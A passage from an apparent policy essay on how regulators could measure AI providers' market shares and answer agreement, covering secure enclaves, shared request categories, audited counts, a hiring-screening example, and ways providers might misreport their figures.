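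Q is harder to compute because it requires multiplying one provider's share by another's, which an enclave could do but masked addition can't. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They both inspect a small program, load it into an enclave and send in their balances, and the program outputs only who has more. Providers could do the same with their counts. Outside researchers would supply the disagreement rates, and the program would output only whether Q met the legal minimum.

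The counts must also be broken down by kind of question. Suppose two models each handle half of all requests, but one answers only legal questions and the other only cooking questions. If the models disagree on 20 per cent of questions, calculating Q from their overall shares gives 0.10. But two users who ask the same question always get the same model, so if each model answers consistently, the true Q is zero.

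The providers would therefore all have to sort their requests into the same categories. If Anthropic used Claude for this and Google used Gemini, some of the apparent differences between their users would come from the classifiers. To avoid this, the providers could all run the same open-weight classifier on their own servers.

None of this cryptography is necessary if providers trust the regulator with their exact counts. It would be more useful in a voluntary scheme, or in one covering American and Chinese companies that would never report to the same government.

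### The parts of a full system

A complete system would need eight parts, and each depends to some extent on the ones before it.

| Part | What exists | What is missing | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common units and market definitions | Token counts for each API request | Agreed definitions of a request, a user and a decision | Regulators and standards bodies |
| Audited counts from every major provider | Billing records and usage logs | Counts by model and purpose, and auditors to check them | Legislators, providers and auditors |
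| Prompts sampled from real use | Anthropic's pilot and donated conversations | Business and API traffic, with the same categories at every provider | Providers and their business customers |
| Fixed snapshots | Dated model names in APIs | Dated names for chatbots, and access to retired versions | Providers and cloud hosts |
| A research API | Ordinary accounts and some free credits | Settings that match the real products, and log-probabilities for vetted researchers | Providers |
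| Enclave access to parameters | Google's test on one chip | Enclaves that span many machines, and code that evaluators can inspect | Providers, cloud companies and chip makers |
| Legal protection for testers | Individual contracts, and some EU rights to data | A general right to test in good faith | Legislators, or providers through their terms of service |
| A body trusted to run it | AI safety institutes, regulators and nonprofits | A mandate, secure facilities and independent funding | Governments |

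The town council that wants to limit how many job applications one model screens would first have to define the unit as a screened application. Providers can't count these from their request logs, so employers or their software suppliers would have to label each request with its purpose and an application number. Adding these labels would require only a small change to an API, but someone would have to make customers use them.

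Next, each provider would report how many applications each version of its models had screened, and an auditor would compare a sample of the reports with employers' own records. Researchers would draw about 2,400 real applications from employers across the town, remove the names, and send the applications through the research API to the most widely used versions. They would have to include the employers' instructions to the models. If privacy law kept the applications from leaving the employers, the test would have to run in an enclave.

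Access to parameters could wait, because the rest of the system would work without it. Counts and definitions are more urgent, because every later step depends on them, and they need no new technology.

Choosing who runs the system mostly means weighing power over providers against trust in the results. The EU's AI Office can already compel providers to answer some questions, but companies and governments elsewhere may not accept its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum already passes information between rivals, but its members would be supervising themselves. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. It could define the units, but a voluntary standard wouldn't oblige anyone to report. It seems better for a standards body to write the definitions and a regulator to collect the counts than for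 either to do both.

### Where the system could fail

A provider might misreport its counts. If A answered 60 million of 100 million requests and the limit were half the market, A would have to report fewer than 40 million to appear to comply, hiding more than a third of its requests.

Auditors could detect missing requests by sending some of their own through ordinary accounts. Each month, the provider would publish a short code committing it to its full log, and the auditors would then ask it to show that their requests were in the log. If the provider had left out a third of all requests at random, ten test requests would have a 98 per cent chance of exposing it. A provider trying to avoid detection would instead leave out everything from one large customer, which these tests would miss. To catch this, auditors would need to compare the log with that customer's bills and cloud hosts' records.

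Rivals could also cheat by inflating their own counts. If B and C sent themselves millions of automated requests, A's share would seem smaller. Counting only requests that an outside customer paid for would prevent the cheapest way of doing this, but it would also leave out free users.

A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't solve either problem. A provider could prove that it had added up its log correctly even if the log was incomplete or full of fake requests.

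A regulator can still estimate market share if one provider refuses to join. Suppose C refuses, and the regulator knows only that A answered 60 million requests and B answered 25 million. A has more than half the market as long as C answered fewer than 35 million. The regulator therefore only needs good evidence that C's count is below that figure, perhaps from revenue or cloud hosts' records. Researchers can still test C's model if it has a public API. The evidence becomes inadequate when A's share is close to half the market or when several large providers refuse, and then only legal compulsion would help.

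Open models that people run on their own computers are the hardest to include. Ansari points out that this use doesn't go through a shared system that anyone could monitor, and suggests regulating the chips instead. But a record of who owns which chips wouldn't show which models run on them, or how much.

The same kind of calculation shows how much unmeasured private use could change the result. If A, B and C answered 100 million requests and A answered 60 million of them, private use would have to exceed 20 million requests before A's share fell below half. A survey of businesses and households might be enough to show whether private use is close to that. To measure disagreement, researchers can download published models, but not versions that a company has fine-tuned and kept to itself, which could well include a bank's lending model.
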